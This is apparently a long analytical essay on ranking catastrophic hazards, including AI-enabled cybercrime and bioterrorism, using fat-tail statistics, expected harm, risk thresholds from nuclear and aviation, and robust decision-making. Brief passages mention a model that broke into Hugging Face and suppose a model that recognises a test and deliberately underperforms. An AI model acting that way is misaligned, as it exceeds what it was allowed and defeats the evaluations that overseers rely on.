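An average of past losses will usually be too low. A record of 100 such incidents has a 95% chance of containing none above $1bn, and records like that average about $5.5m, half the true mean. Adding one $5bn loss to such a record raises the average to about $55m. Even a record of 1,000 incidents has a 61% chance of containing none above $1bn. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates the effect with people's heights. If Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average, 180 million of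 them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

A single severity score has the same problem. On a scale with tenfold bands, like the British risk register's, the median event falls in the band for millions, the mean in the band for tens of millions, and the events that cause half the harm in the band for billions or above. Scoring a "reasonable worst case" helps only partly. If the assessor uses the loss that only one event in 100 exceeds, which is $66m, about two thirds of the expected harm still comes from larger events.

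### Epidemics, wars and terrorist attacks

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) estimates a tail exponent from 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people. Clauset estimated one from wars between states, and *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) estimates one from deadly terrorist attacks worldwide. Papers on conflict usually report the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the tail exponent, so the table lists their figures after subtracting one.

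| Harm | Record | Tail exponent | Mean if deaths had no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in epidemics | 72 epidemics, 429 BC to 2020 | about 0.6 | Infinite |
| Battle deaths in wars between states | 95 wars, 1823–2003 | about 0.5 | Infinite |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 13,274 attacks, 1968–2007 | about 1.4 | Finite |

*Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) found exponents of 0.54 to 0.64 for conflict deaths in three databases, and about 0.5 for earthquake deaths. The raw death tolls are also consistent with fat tails. The Second World War killed 16.6 million people in battle, compared with a median of 7,900 for wars between states, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025). Epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's record killed a mean of 4.9 million people and a median of 76,000, and the Black Death accounts for nearly two fifths of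 the deaths in that record.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and disputes the conclusion. He found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits them as well as a power law does. Random samples from that log-normal had statistics that looked just like those of the real record. He also showed that the record is badly incomplete. It contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000.

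Corral argues persuasively that the data can't settle the shape of the tail, but his alternative, a log-normal, gives an assessor no reason to expect less harm. With his fitted values and deaths limited to the world's population, its mean is about 14 million deaths per epidemic, compared with Cirillo and Taleb's corrected mean of 7 million, which allows for the same limit. The log-normal isn't fat-tailed by Corral's definition, which covers only power laws, but most of its expected harm still comes from rare extremes.

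Researchers disagree about whether the risk of war has fallen. Only five wars that began between 1940 and 2003 killed more than 26,625 people in battle, while ten began between 1914 and 1939. Clauset simulated histories with a constant risk of war, and 62% contained a period at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimates that the relative peace would have to last about another century to be statistical evidence that the risk had changed. Other researchers divide deaths by world population, which nearly always makes war appear to decline. Clauset objects that there is little evidence that violence grows in proportion to population.

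The terrorism estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve. Clauset and Woodard estimated the probability of an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 over the 40 years of their record. A power law gave 30 to 35%, a stretched exponential 19% and a log-normal 11%, and the data could not rule out any of the three. In a published *Discussion* of the paper, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data with known probabilities. In two of six set-ups, intervals that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. Clauset and Woodard (2014) replied in their *Rejoinder* that the sizes of attacks follow a remarkably smooth pattern worldwide, which suggests that frequent small attacks carry information about rare large ones.

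Applying any of this to harm from AI is an inference, because the record of AI incidents is short and contains no catastrophe, so nobody can estimate a tail from it. The inference is strongest for biology, because a pathogen made with a chatbot's help would spread like any other. It is plausible for malware that copies itself between networks, and weak for thefts from bank accounts, where the balance limits the loss. There are no data on loss of control to fit a distribution to.

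The unit of analysis can also affect whether the mean is finite. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars, but about 1.5 for individual attacks within a war. An assessor might therefore find a finite mean when scoring single cyberattacks but not when scoring whole campaigns.

### Scoring the chance of exceeding a loss

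An assessor can score exceedance probabilities, the chances per year that the harm passes each of several stated sizes, instead of relying on one severity figure. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve contains the same information. Insurers' catastrophe models use these probabilities, often expressed as return periods, where a loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded each year is a "100-year" loss. In health research, *Applications of Extreme Value Theory in Public Health* estimates a 3% chance each year that weekly deaths from pneumonia and influenza will pass 12 per 100,000 people, the highest rate in its data.

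Suppose $15bn is the smallest loss Hazard C can cause, and its losses above that have a tail exponent of 1.1. Hazards A and B keep their fixed losses of $12bn and $1.2tn.

| Chance per year of a loss above | Hazard A | Hazard B | Hazard C with a fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 30% | 0.8% | 6% |
| $100bn | 0 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| $1tn | 0 | 0.8% | 0.06% |
| $10tn | 0 | 0 | 0.005% |

C's expected harm rises from $0.9bn to $9.9bn a year, and C moves from last place to first. Unlike the single figure, the table shows where the change comes from and lets each reader use the row they need. An insurer that would fail after a $100bn loss should treat B and C as equally urgent, while a ministry that handles ordinary emergencies should start with A.

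The order differs from row to row, so somebody still has to decide how much each size of loss matters. The bottom rows were also calculated from the formula with an invented exponent. For real AI hazards, experts would have to estimate them without ever having seen a loss that large.

### Weitzman's theorem and the limit on losses

A fat-tailed hazard may have no finite expected harm. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this could happen in the cost-benefit analysis of climate change, a result known as the dismal theorem.

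Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide has a fat tail, even after people learn all they can from the limited observations available. Those observations provide little evidence about extremes beyond past experience. He very roughly estimates that doubling greenhouse gases has a 5% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C.

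Weitzman then adds a standard assumption about welfare, that each further loss hurts more the poorer people already are, with no limit as consumption approaches zero. This makes the expected harm infinite, because the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost anything now to have slightly more in the worst future. To get a finite answer, he puts a value on avoiding the end of civilisation, similar to the value economists put on saving a life. The result depends heavily on that value, which is presumably very large and no one can measure.

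William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, replied that a fat tail alone does not produce the infinity. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simple version. Suppose the probability density of consumption *c* near zero is proportional to *c*ᵏ, and let *h* measure how sharply welfare falls as people get poorer. Expected welfare is finite whenever:

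*k* + 2 − *h* > 0

With *k* = 1.5 and *h* = 2.5, the left side is 1 and the answer is finite. With *k* = 1 and *h* = 3.5, the left side is −0.5 and the answer is infinite. The theorem requires a very fat tail, very strong aversion to poverty, or some of both.

Nordhaus also rejects the assumption of unlimited loss, which implies that society would spend $10tn to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. He would treat near-zero consumption as an extremely large but finite loss. He adds that ancient climate records put a ceiling on how sensitive the climate can be, and that the distribution of past economic collapses doesn't have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. Finally, the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their size would make no difference to what anyone should do.

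Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the formal version. That seems the right part to keep. A limit on losses removes the infinity, but the score then depends on where the assessor puts the limit. This is Hazard C's expected harm per year under two tail exponents:

| Largest possible loss | Exponent 1.1 | Exponent 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| $1tn | $4.0bn | $11bn |
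| $10tn | $5.2bn | $29bn |
| $100tn | $6.2bn | $75bn |
| $1,000tn | $6.9bn | $190bn |
| No limit | $9.9bn | Infinite |

The table applies a test that Nordhaus describes for building codes near an earthquake fault. Planners consider increasingly rare earthquakes and see whether the safe distance keeps growing. With an exponent of 1.1, Hazard C's score changes slowly, and C ranks between A and B for every limit shown. With an exponent of 0.6, each tenfold rise in the limit multiplies the score by about 2.5, and C ranks first for every limit shown. An assessor should run this test on any hazard that might be fat-tailed and report the limit beside the score. If the score doesn't level off as the limit rises, choosing the limit means judging how much worse a ruined civilisation is than a ruined economy, and more data on past incidents can't answer that question.

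### When the calculation may be wrong

Low probabilities raise a different problem. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion assumes that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the event that the argument is sound:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

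The report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument holds. Suppose this chance is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from possible flaws in the argument.

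Scientific arguments probably fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, and journals retract papers only for the worst flaws. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. The theory or model behind an argument can also be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

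Their main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter at under 2 in a billion for each year a collider at Brookhaven ran. The argument took around 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed a gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis still found the risk negligible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar point about a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the later collider near Geneva.

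Uncertainty nearly always raises a reported chance of one in a billion, because the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. It would lower a reported chance near 100%. Some worry that the argument forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own method, and find that even with a 90% chance that it is mistaken, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in 10 million.

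The correction matters most for hazards with very low forecasts. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 essay on risk assessment, dismisses the worry that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could justify anything, because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the 272-expert panel's estimates, but a quarter of the forecasters in the laboratory study put the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less. If a 0.005% forecast has a 10% chance of resting on a mistake, and the chance of an outbreak is 1% in that case, the total is about 0.1%, some 20 times the original. The same 10% chance of a mistake would barely change Hazard A's 30%.

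A developer's claim that its model can't do serious harm also holds only if the tests measure the right skill, the model tried its best, and the safeguards work. OpenAI relied on an argument of this kind when it decided not to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face, and the argument failed.

Ord and colleagues suggest having other people repeat the calculation, having a "red team" argue for danger against a "blue team" that tries to judge it neutrally, and checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. The most useful check is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A model's poor test scores and the limits on who can use it provide partly independent arguments that it is safe, much more so than two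 test suites written by the same team.

An assessor can therefore report two numbers beside any very low probability: the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, and the chance of harm if it is wrong. The second is close to guesswork, as Ord and colleagues concede, but leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

### Attackers who choose their target

Epidemics don't read the risk register, but criminals and terrorists can respond to what defenders do. American homeland security agencies have often scored attacks with this formula:

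risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

It puts numbers on the three factors in the Federation of American Scientists' briefing: the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the loss if it does. The formula for AI-enabled cybercrime has the same form but uses the number of attempts instead of the chance of an attack.

Suppose one capable group will attack either a payments network, where a successful attack would cause $10bn in losses, or a port system, where it would cause $8bn. Either attack would have a 50% chance of success. Analysts think there is an 80% chance that the group chooses payments, so the formula gives $4bn for payments and $0.8bn for ports. The defender can afford to cut the success rate to 10% at the payments network alone, or to 30% at both.

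| Defence | Remaining harm, with the analysts' threat figures | Remaining harm, if the group picks the more damaging target |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.8bn | $5.0bn |
| Payments only | $1.6bn | $4.0bn |
| Both | $2.9bn | $3.0bn |

Protecting both payments and the ports is the better purchase, because the group moves to the ports once payments are protected, and half of its attacks there still succeed. Protecting payments alone looks far better only if the threat figures are held fixed, and the 80% stops being accurate once someone acts on it.

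In a 2008 paper, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, Cox argued that assigning probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions gives ambiguous or mistaken results, because those actions depend on what the opponent knows and wants. He also argued that the three factors are correlated, so multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer. For example, if a company's network has an open flaw on one day in ten and a group attacks on one day in ten, multiplying the two rates gives one success every 100 days, but a group that waits for the flaw succeeds every ten days.

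Past attack frequencies also reflect the defences in place at the time. Clauset and Woodard note that their method takes no account of who the attackers are or of efforts to stop them, so their results depend on defences staying roughly as they have been. A low rate of past attacks is therefore a poor argument for removing a safeguard that helped keep the rate low.

### The 2008 review and the reply

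The US Department of Homeland Security faced this criticism over its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into successive steps with a probability at each. Some steps were the terrorists' own decisions, such as which pathogen to use, and experts assigned probabilities to these decisions as they would to a pump failure.

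A US National Research Council committee reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and advised against using the assessment in its existing form. The committee thought the method needlessly complicated and wanted models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and pursue their own goals. It also wanted the assessment to help officials choose between defences, which a ranking of pathogens does not do by itself.

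The department kept using event trees. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), who included a department official, defended the approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They argued no single method was likely to be enough for such a new field. A probability for a terrorist's choice can express the defender's uncertainty about that choice, and analysts can revise it when defences change. Models of a calculating opponent assume that analysts know what the opponent wants and how well informed the opponent is.

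The reply is partly right. Terrorist groups often stay with weapons they know, so a model in which they switch instantly to the worst available pathogen will overstate how much they adapt. But published rankings usually don't revise their probabilities when defences change, and the committee was right to insist on this step.

For AI hazards, an assessor can list the ways an attacker might respond to each proposed safeguard and score the safeguard by the harm that remains after the attacker's best response. Criminals blocked by one company's filters may switch to a rival's model or download an open one, so harm through the first model falls by more than total harm does. The assessor can report both columns of the table above, one for attackers who never adapt and one for attackers who adapt perfectly. Protecting both targets leaves $2.9–3.0bn of harm in either case, while protecting payments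 alone leaves between $1.6bn and $4.0bn, depending on how well attackers adapt.

Any list of attackers' responses will be incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse of advanced models are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. Loss of control may add a new kind of opponent, since a model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly would be adapting to the assessment itself.

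### Hazards that share a cause

An adaptive attacker links the scores of two targets, because protecting one raises the threat to the other. A shared cause instead makes risks rise together. Thieves who steal a model's weights remove its safeguards against cyber offence, biological weapons uplift and persuasion all at once. Koessler and Schuett warn that catastrophic risks may be so intertwined with other risks that assessing them in isolation gives an incomplete picture.

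Suppose four hazards each have a 10% chance per year and a loss of $30bn.

| | Independent hazards | One shared cause triggers all four |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $12bn | $12bn |
| Chance of at least one | 34% | 10% |
| Chance of all four, a $120bn loss | 0.01% | 10% |

Expected harms are the only scores that can be added in either case, provided no scenario is counted twice and the hazards don't make each other worse. Adding the four likelihoods gives 40%, which is wrong in both columns, and a matrix would show four identical dots whichever column was true. If simultaneous disasters also overwhelm the emergency services and double the total loss, the shared cause raises expected harm as well, to $24bn.

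Cross-impact analysis, one of the techniques Koessler and Schuett review, asks experts how likely each event is and how the events affect one another. In a simpler version, the assessor first estimates the chance of the cause, such as a leak of a model's weights, and then how likely each hazard is with and without it. This also counts the full benefit of safeguards that act on the cause. In the example, a $1bn security programme that halved the chance of the shared cause would avert $6bn a year, but someone scoring a single hazard would count only $1.5bn of that.

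A patient panel could discuss all 45 pairs of ten hazards, but not all 1,024 possible combinations. The 272 experts in the study were not asked about any of these combinations. A panel with time for only a few more questions should start with the causes that would disable several safeguards at once.

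## Turning scores into a ranking and a decision

The three methods rank Hazards A, B and C in three different orders. Some of the disagreement comes from the matrix's wide bands, but most would remain even with perfect data, because the orders suit different decisions.

| Method | Order | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | A, C, B | Which emergency to rehearse this year |
| Expected harm | B, A, C | Which hazard to eliminate, if the cost is the same for each |
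| ITN scoring | C, B, A | Where to spend the next dollar |

The matrix ranks the hazards in the same order as their likelihoods (30%, 6% and 0.8% a year). A ministry planning its emergency exercises could use this order, since it is far more likely to face Hazard A this year than Hazard B. But it could get the same order just by sorting the likelihoods.

Expected harm suits decisions about whether to remove a hazard entirely or leave it alone. If a regulator could eliminate one of the three hazards with a single rule, and every rule cost the same, it should eliminate Hazard B.

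The ITN order is for deciding where to add money to what others already spend. An extra dollar averts $2.25 of harm on Hazard C, $0.96 on B and $0.18 on A. A foundation that funded B, the top hazard by expected harm, would therefore achieve less than half of what its grant could, and one that funded A, the top hazard on the matrix, would achieve less than a tenth.

Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to use several assessment techniques and to set up procedures that make the results count in decisions. But when several results are available, people can choose whichever ranking they like best. An organisation should therefore name the decision, and which ranking will guide it, before anyone calculates a score.

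### Dividing a whole budget

People can easily misread the ITN order as a guide to the whole budget. Suppose one body controlled all $2.22bn that the world spends on the three hazards. It would avert the most harm when the last dollar spent on each hazard did the same good, because otherwise it could gain by moving a dollar. Under logarithmic returns, the last dollar averts *I* × *T* / *r*, where *I* is importance, *T* is tractability and *r* is current spending. The returns are equal when spending is proportional to *I* × *T*:

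best share for a hazard = (*I* × *T* for that hazard) / (sum of *I* × *T* over all hazards)

| | *I* × *T* | Current spending | Best spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | $360m | $2bn (90%) | $1.34bn (60%) |
| Hazard B | $192m | $0.2bn (9%) | $0.71bn (32%) |
| Hazard C | $45m | $0.02bn (1%) | $0.17bn (8%) |

Hazard A ranks last in the ITN order but still gets most of the money. Neglectedness doesn't appear in the formula for the best shares, because it describes only where the money is now. Neglectedness does make C the best place for the next dollar, since C has about an eighth of the funding it should have.

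Moving to the best shares would avert about $195m more harm a year without new money. The last dollar spent on each hazard would then avert 27 cents of harm. Since that is less than a dollar, a body that could also reduce total spending would cut it to about $600m, including a cut of more than four fifths to Hazard A's funding. The assumption of constant tractability is not reliable over so large a change. The proposed eightfold rise for C deserves similar caution, because the field would have to find people who can use the money.

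Few funders control the whole budget. A foundation that has $100m of new money and can't redirect what others spend should give only to C until it has spent about $27m there. At that point C's return equals B's, and the foundation should divide the rest between them. C ends up with $41m, B with $59m and A with nothing. Hazard A should get new money only after about $1.1bn has gone to the other two.

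### How much risk is too much

A ranking compares hazards with one another, so it can't show whether any of them is tolerable. A risk threshold does this by stating how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points.

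"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" proposes that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are more principled because they concern the harm itself, and applying one limit to every hazard would help a company spend its safety budget consistently. But companies can't yet estimate risk reliably enough to base each release decision on it.

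Suppose a company will tolerate $1bn a year of added harm from ransomware against large organisations. In the calculation for cyberattacks, AI adds 5,000 attempts a year and each success costs $4m, so the company reaches its limit at a success rate of 5%:

5,000 × 0.05 × $4m = $1bn

The company could then require stronger safeguards for any model that completes the 32-step network test more than one time in 20. If cybercrime costs $100bn a year instead of $500bn, AI adds only 1,000 attempts, and the same limit allows a success rate of 25%. If cybercrime costs $1tn, the limit allows 2.5%. The uncertainty about harm remains, but it now affects a single choice the company makes in advance. After that, two auditors who run the test enough times should get similar answers.

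Anterola and colleagues use their harm estimates in this way and say that the estimates don't determine release decisions. They also cite AI companies' 2024 Seoul commitments, which call for thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. According to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, every developer's safety framework already has predefined thresholds that trigger closer inspection and sometimes stronger safeguards. There is less agreement on where to set them, and *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) says it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

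### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Older industries have worked on the same problem for decades. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for its benefits and expect someone to keep reducing it, and they accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is.

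HSE based its limits on risks that people already ran. It judged that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. For members of the public, it set a limit of 1 in 10,000 from any large industrial plant, which was also the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. New nuclear stations have to meet a benchmark of 1 in 100,000. Below about 1 in a million, HSE considers a risk broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limit, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), given the benefits of the activity and the cost of reducing the risk further. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns other major accident hazards, describes the same three regions.

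Limits on the risk that one plant poses to one person are poorly suited to AI. Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths a year from AI-assisted bioterrorism, spread over 8 billion people, is an annual risk of less than 2 in a million per person, close to the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But those deaths would come in epidemics that could each kill millions, and HSE considers risk to society separately from risk to individuals because some events kill many people at once.

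The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets safety goals by comparing the risk from a reactor with the other dangers people face. The chance that someone living nearby dies promptly from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their chance of dying in other accidents, and a similar goal covers cancer. The NRC treats these figures as goals, not limits. Because they are difficult to calculate, *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* explains, the NRC derived simpler goals that a designer can check, such as a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000. Capability thresholds are meant to do a similar job for AI. But nuclear engineers have models that connect core damage to deaths, and nobody has an equally good model that connects a score on a hacking test to harm.

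Aviation regulators set a limit for each level of severity. These figures are from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for aircraft manufacturers:

| Failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
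| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

This is a risk matrix with an explicit line between allowed and prohibited risks. Each step up in severity, from minor to catastrophic, lowers the permitted probability by a factor of 100.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation by the British officials who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They believed that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one in 10 million for all such faults. They then assumed an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed under these rules have been acceptably safe. It also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe,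 and doesn't accept meeting the number as enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

An AI company that copied this rule would have to settle on a list of hazards first. If it allowed each hazard one unit of risk and then split 100 hazards into 1,000, it would permit ten times as much total risk.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD discussed the comparison at the AI Action Summit with experts from AI companies, nuclear power and aviation. According to their summary, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants thought similar limits would be hard to set because AI models are general-purpose, keep changing and have little history of incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. That is a good reason to start early, but Concorde's regulators already knew how often aircraft crashed, and among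 the AI hazards only cybercrime has a comparable record.

Meeting a limit can also require a reduction that no budget could pay for. Suppose a government won't tolerate more than a 0.5% yearly chance of a $1tn loss. Hazards A and C can't cause such a loss, but Hazard B, at 0.8%, is over the limit. Its probability would have to fall by three eighths, which at a tractability of 0.02 would take about 140 million times the current spending. The government would have to restrict the capability behind Hazard B, or admit that it tolerates more risk than its limit allows.

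### Testing whether the order holds

Before acting on a ranking, an assessor should check how easily neighbouring hazards could swap places. Suppose the ranges given earlier for the three likelihoods are 90% intervals of log-normal distributions, and each tractability could be three times higher or lower. Hazard C then has about a 74% chance of giving a better return than B. A has a 90% chance of ranking below B and a 99% chance of ranking below C. The ranking should therefore put C and B in a shared top group, with C more likely to be first, and A probably last.

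The assessor can then change one input at a time and record the value at which the top two swap:

| Input | Value used | B overtakes C if it is | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's likelihood | 6% | Below 2.6% | 3–12% |
| B's likelihood | 0.8% | Above 1.9% | 0.2–3.2% |
| C's tractability | 0.05 | Below 0.021 | 0.017–0.15 |
| B's tractability | 0.02 | Above 0.047 | 0.007–0.06 |
| C's current spending | $20m | Above $47m | Depends on whose spending counts |

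Changing C's likelihood alone can't change the order, so more work on it would be a poor use of time. Current spending is the easiest input to check, because someone only has to look for projects that the first count missed. Two smaller errors in the same direction could together swap two risks even if neither would do so alone, so the assessor should also try plausible combinations of changes.

The most useful thing to study is B's likelihood, and the assessor can estimate how much an answer would be worth. Suppose B's yearly chance is either 0.2%, with a probability of 80%, or 3.2%, with a probability of 20%. The average is still 0.8%. A dollar spent on B averts $0.24 of harm in the low case and $3.84 in the high case, while a dollar spent on C averts $2.25 in both. Without a study, the funder chooses C. With a perfect study, the funder chooses C in the low case and B in the high case,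 and averts on average:

0.8 × $2.25 + 0.2 × $3.84 = $2.57 per dollar

For a funder with $1m, the study is worth buying if it costs less than about $124,000, because the remaining money then does enough extra good to make up for the cost. A larger budget would justify a more expensive study. These figures are upper limits, because no real study is perfect. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, hardly changed forecasters' estimates of the risk of a large outbreak.

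Information also has to arrive in time to affect the decision. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind about a risk, and whether they expect that evidence before the chance to address the risk has passed. A three-year study of B's likelihood would finish too late to help a company that has to decide on a release in six months.

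None of these tests helps with hazards that have no score. HSE faced a milder version of this problem when it estimated nuclear risks. Engineers had calculated that the chance of an uncontrolled release was about 1 in a million a year, but they had left out factors they couldn't quantify at the time. To allow for those factors, HSE estimated that the true figure was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000.

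A funder can make a similar allowance by keeping a reserve for unscored hazards. If the foundation in the example reserves $10m of its $100m, it averts about $7.5m less harm. The reserve is worthwhile if work on the unscored hazards would avert at least 75 cents of harm per dollar, or if it pays for evidence that lets the foundation score them. No formula gives the right size for the reserve, so the foundation should fix the amount before scoring begins. Otherwise, people who favour the scored hazards will find reasons to spend it.

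### When nobody trusts the probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probabilities or even on how the future might unfold, so an average weighted by probabilities that nobody believes is a weak basis for a decision.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making, a method for finding a plan that does reasonably well in many possible futures. The analyst lists the futures, calculates how each plan would do in each one, finds where the leading plan fails badly, and changes that plan to reduce the failure. A common measure is regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have achieved.

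Suppose the foundation with $100m refuses to put odds on B's likelihood, and considers only the two cases from the study:

| Plan | Harm averted if B's chance is 0.2% | Harm averted if B's chance is 3.2% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to C | $81m | $81m | $231m |
| All to B | $19m | $311m | $61m |
| $59m to B, $41m to C | $62m | $249m | $62m |
| $75m to B, $25m to C | $52m | $281m | $30m |

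The last plan has the smallest worst regret, and the foundation can find it without any probabilities. If the odds really are 80 to 20, this robust plan averts an average of $98m, only about $2m less than the $100m averted by the plan with $59m for B. Giving everything to either hazard averts only about $80m.

But the plan depends on which futures the analyst lists. Adding one in which B's yearly chance is 10% moves the most robust plan to about $92m for B, even if hardly anyone believes that future is possible. The analyst avoids stating probabilities but still has to decide which futures are likely enough to include. It is therefore best to use the method to find the futures in which a plan fails, and to let people argue about how seriously to take them.

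The Federation of American Scientists uses a looser version of this approach. It recommends policies that should work whether AI turns out to be hype, a normal technology or a route to superintelligence, such as better testing, stronger defences and crisis planning. It also wants governments to track a few warning signs, including how long AI systems can work autonomously, and to tie decisions to them. These are sensible recommendations, but the approach favours measures with few opponents. A strict limit on AI development might be essential if AI leads to superintelligence but a serious mistake otherwise, so it would be unlikely to make the list, even if most of the possible harm lay in the superintelligence scenario.

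A funder can also spread its money across the three views of AI, for example by giving a third of its budget to people who hold each view and letting each group follow its own ranking. One mistaken view then can't waste the whole budget. But equal shares are also a judgement about how much each view deserves, and anyone who divides one view into two can double its share. A share may also be too small for a project to work, as with a defence that needs $100m a year. And the groups could work against each other, for example if one pays to make powerful models freely available while another pays to restrict them.

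### Who set the values

The summary of the summit meeting describes thresholds as answers to the question "how safe is safe enough?" and warns that precise numbers can hide the value judgements behind them. HSE based its nuclear document on the principle that experts alone shouldn't judge whether a risk is tolerable, because the people who bear it should have a say. A ranking can follow this principle by naming whoever chose the value of a life, the period, the baseline, the limit on losses and which hazards to leave out.

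The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, published in March, lacks this kind of record. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) presents it as the view of all the agencies. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) reports that the assessment has three broad categories and includes AI and quantum computing among the technological challenges.

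AI is far more prominent in the latest US intelligence threat assessment than in the 2024 and 2025 editions, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). But the assessment contains no meaningful discussion of AI's role in disinformation or election interference, which officials had discussed at length in 2024. The agencies published no likelihood or severity scores that would explain either change.

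Readers therefore can't tell whether the agencies thought AI disinformation had become less likely, less harmful or someone else's job. Officials may instead have chosen the topics before any analysis. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, told senators that the assessment was "following the structure of priorities" in an existing document. Defense One reports that the Trump administration and the Republican party had spent two years dismantling efforts against misinformation, while the European Union's foreign policy chief was still warning about AI's effect on democracies. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that politics influenced the list. Secrecy is a weak excuse for the missing scores, since the British government publishes the bands in its risk register while keeping the evidence classified.

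### Judging someone else's ranking

Anyone who receives a finished ranking can ask its authors these questions:

- Which decision is it for: preparing for an event, permitting something, or spending money?
- Who drew up the list of hazards, which ones did they leave out, and why?
- Do all the scores cover the same period, baseline and safeguards, and are they still in date?
- Which hazards could swap places within the ranges of their estimates?
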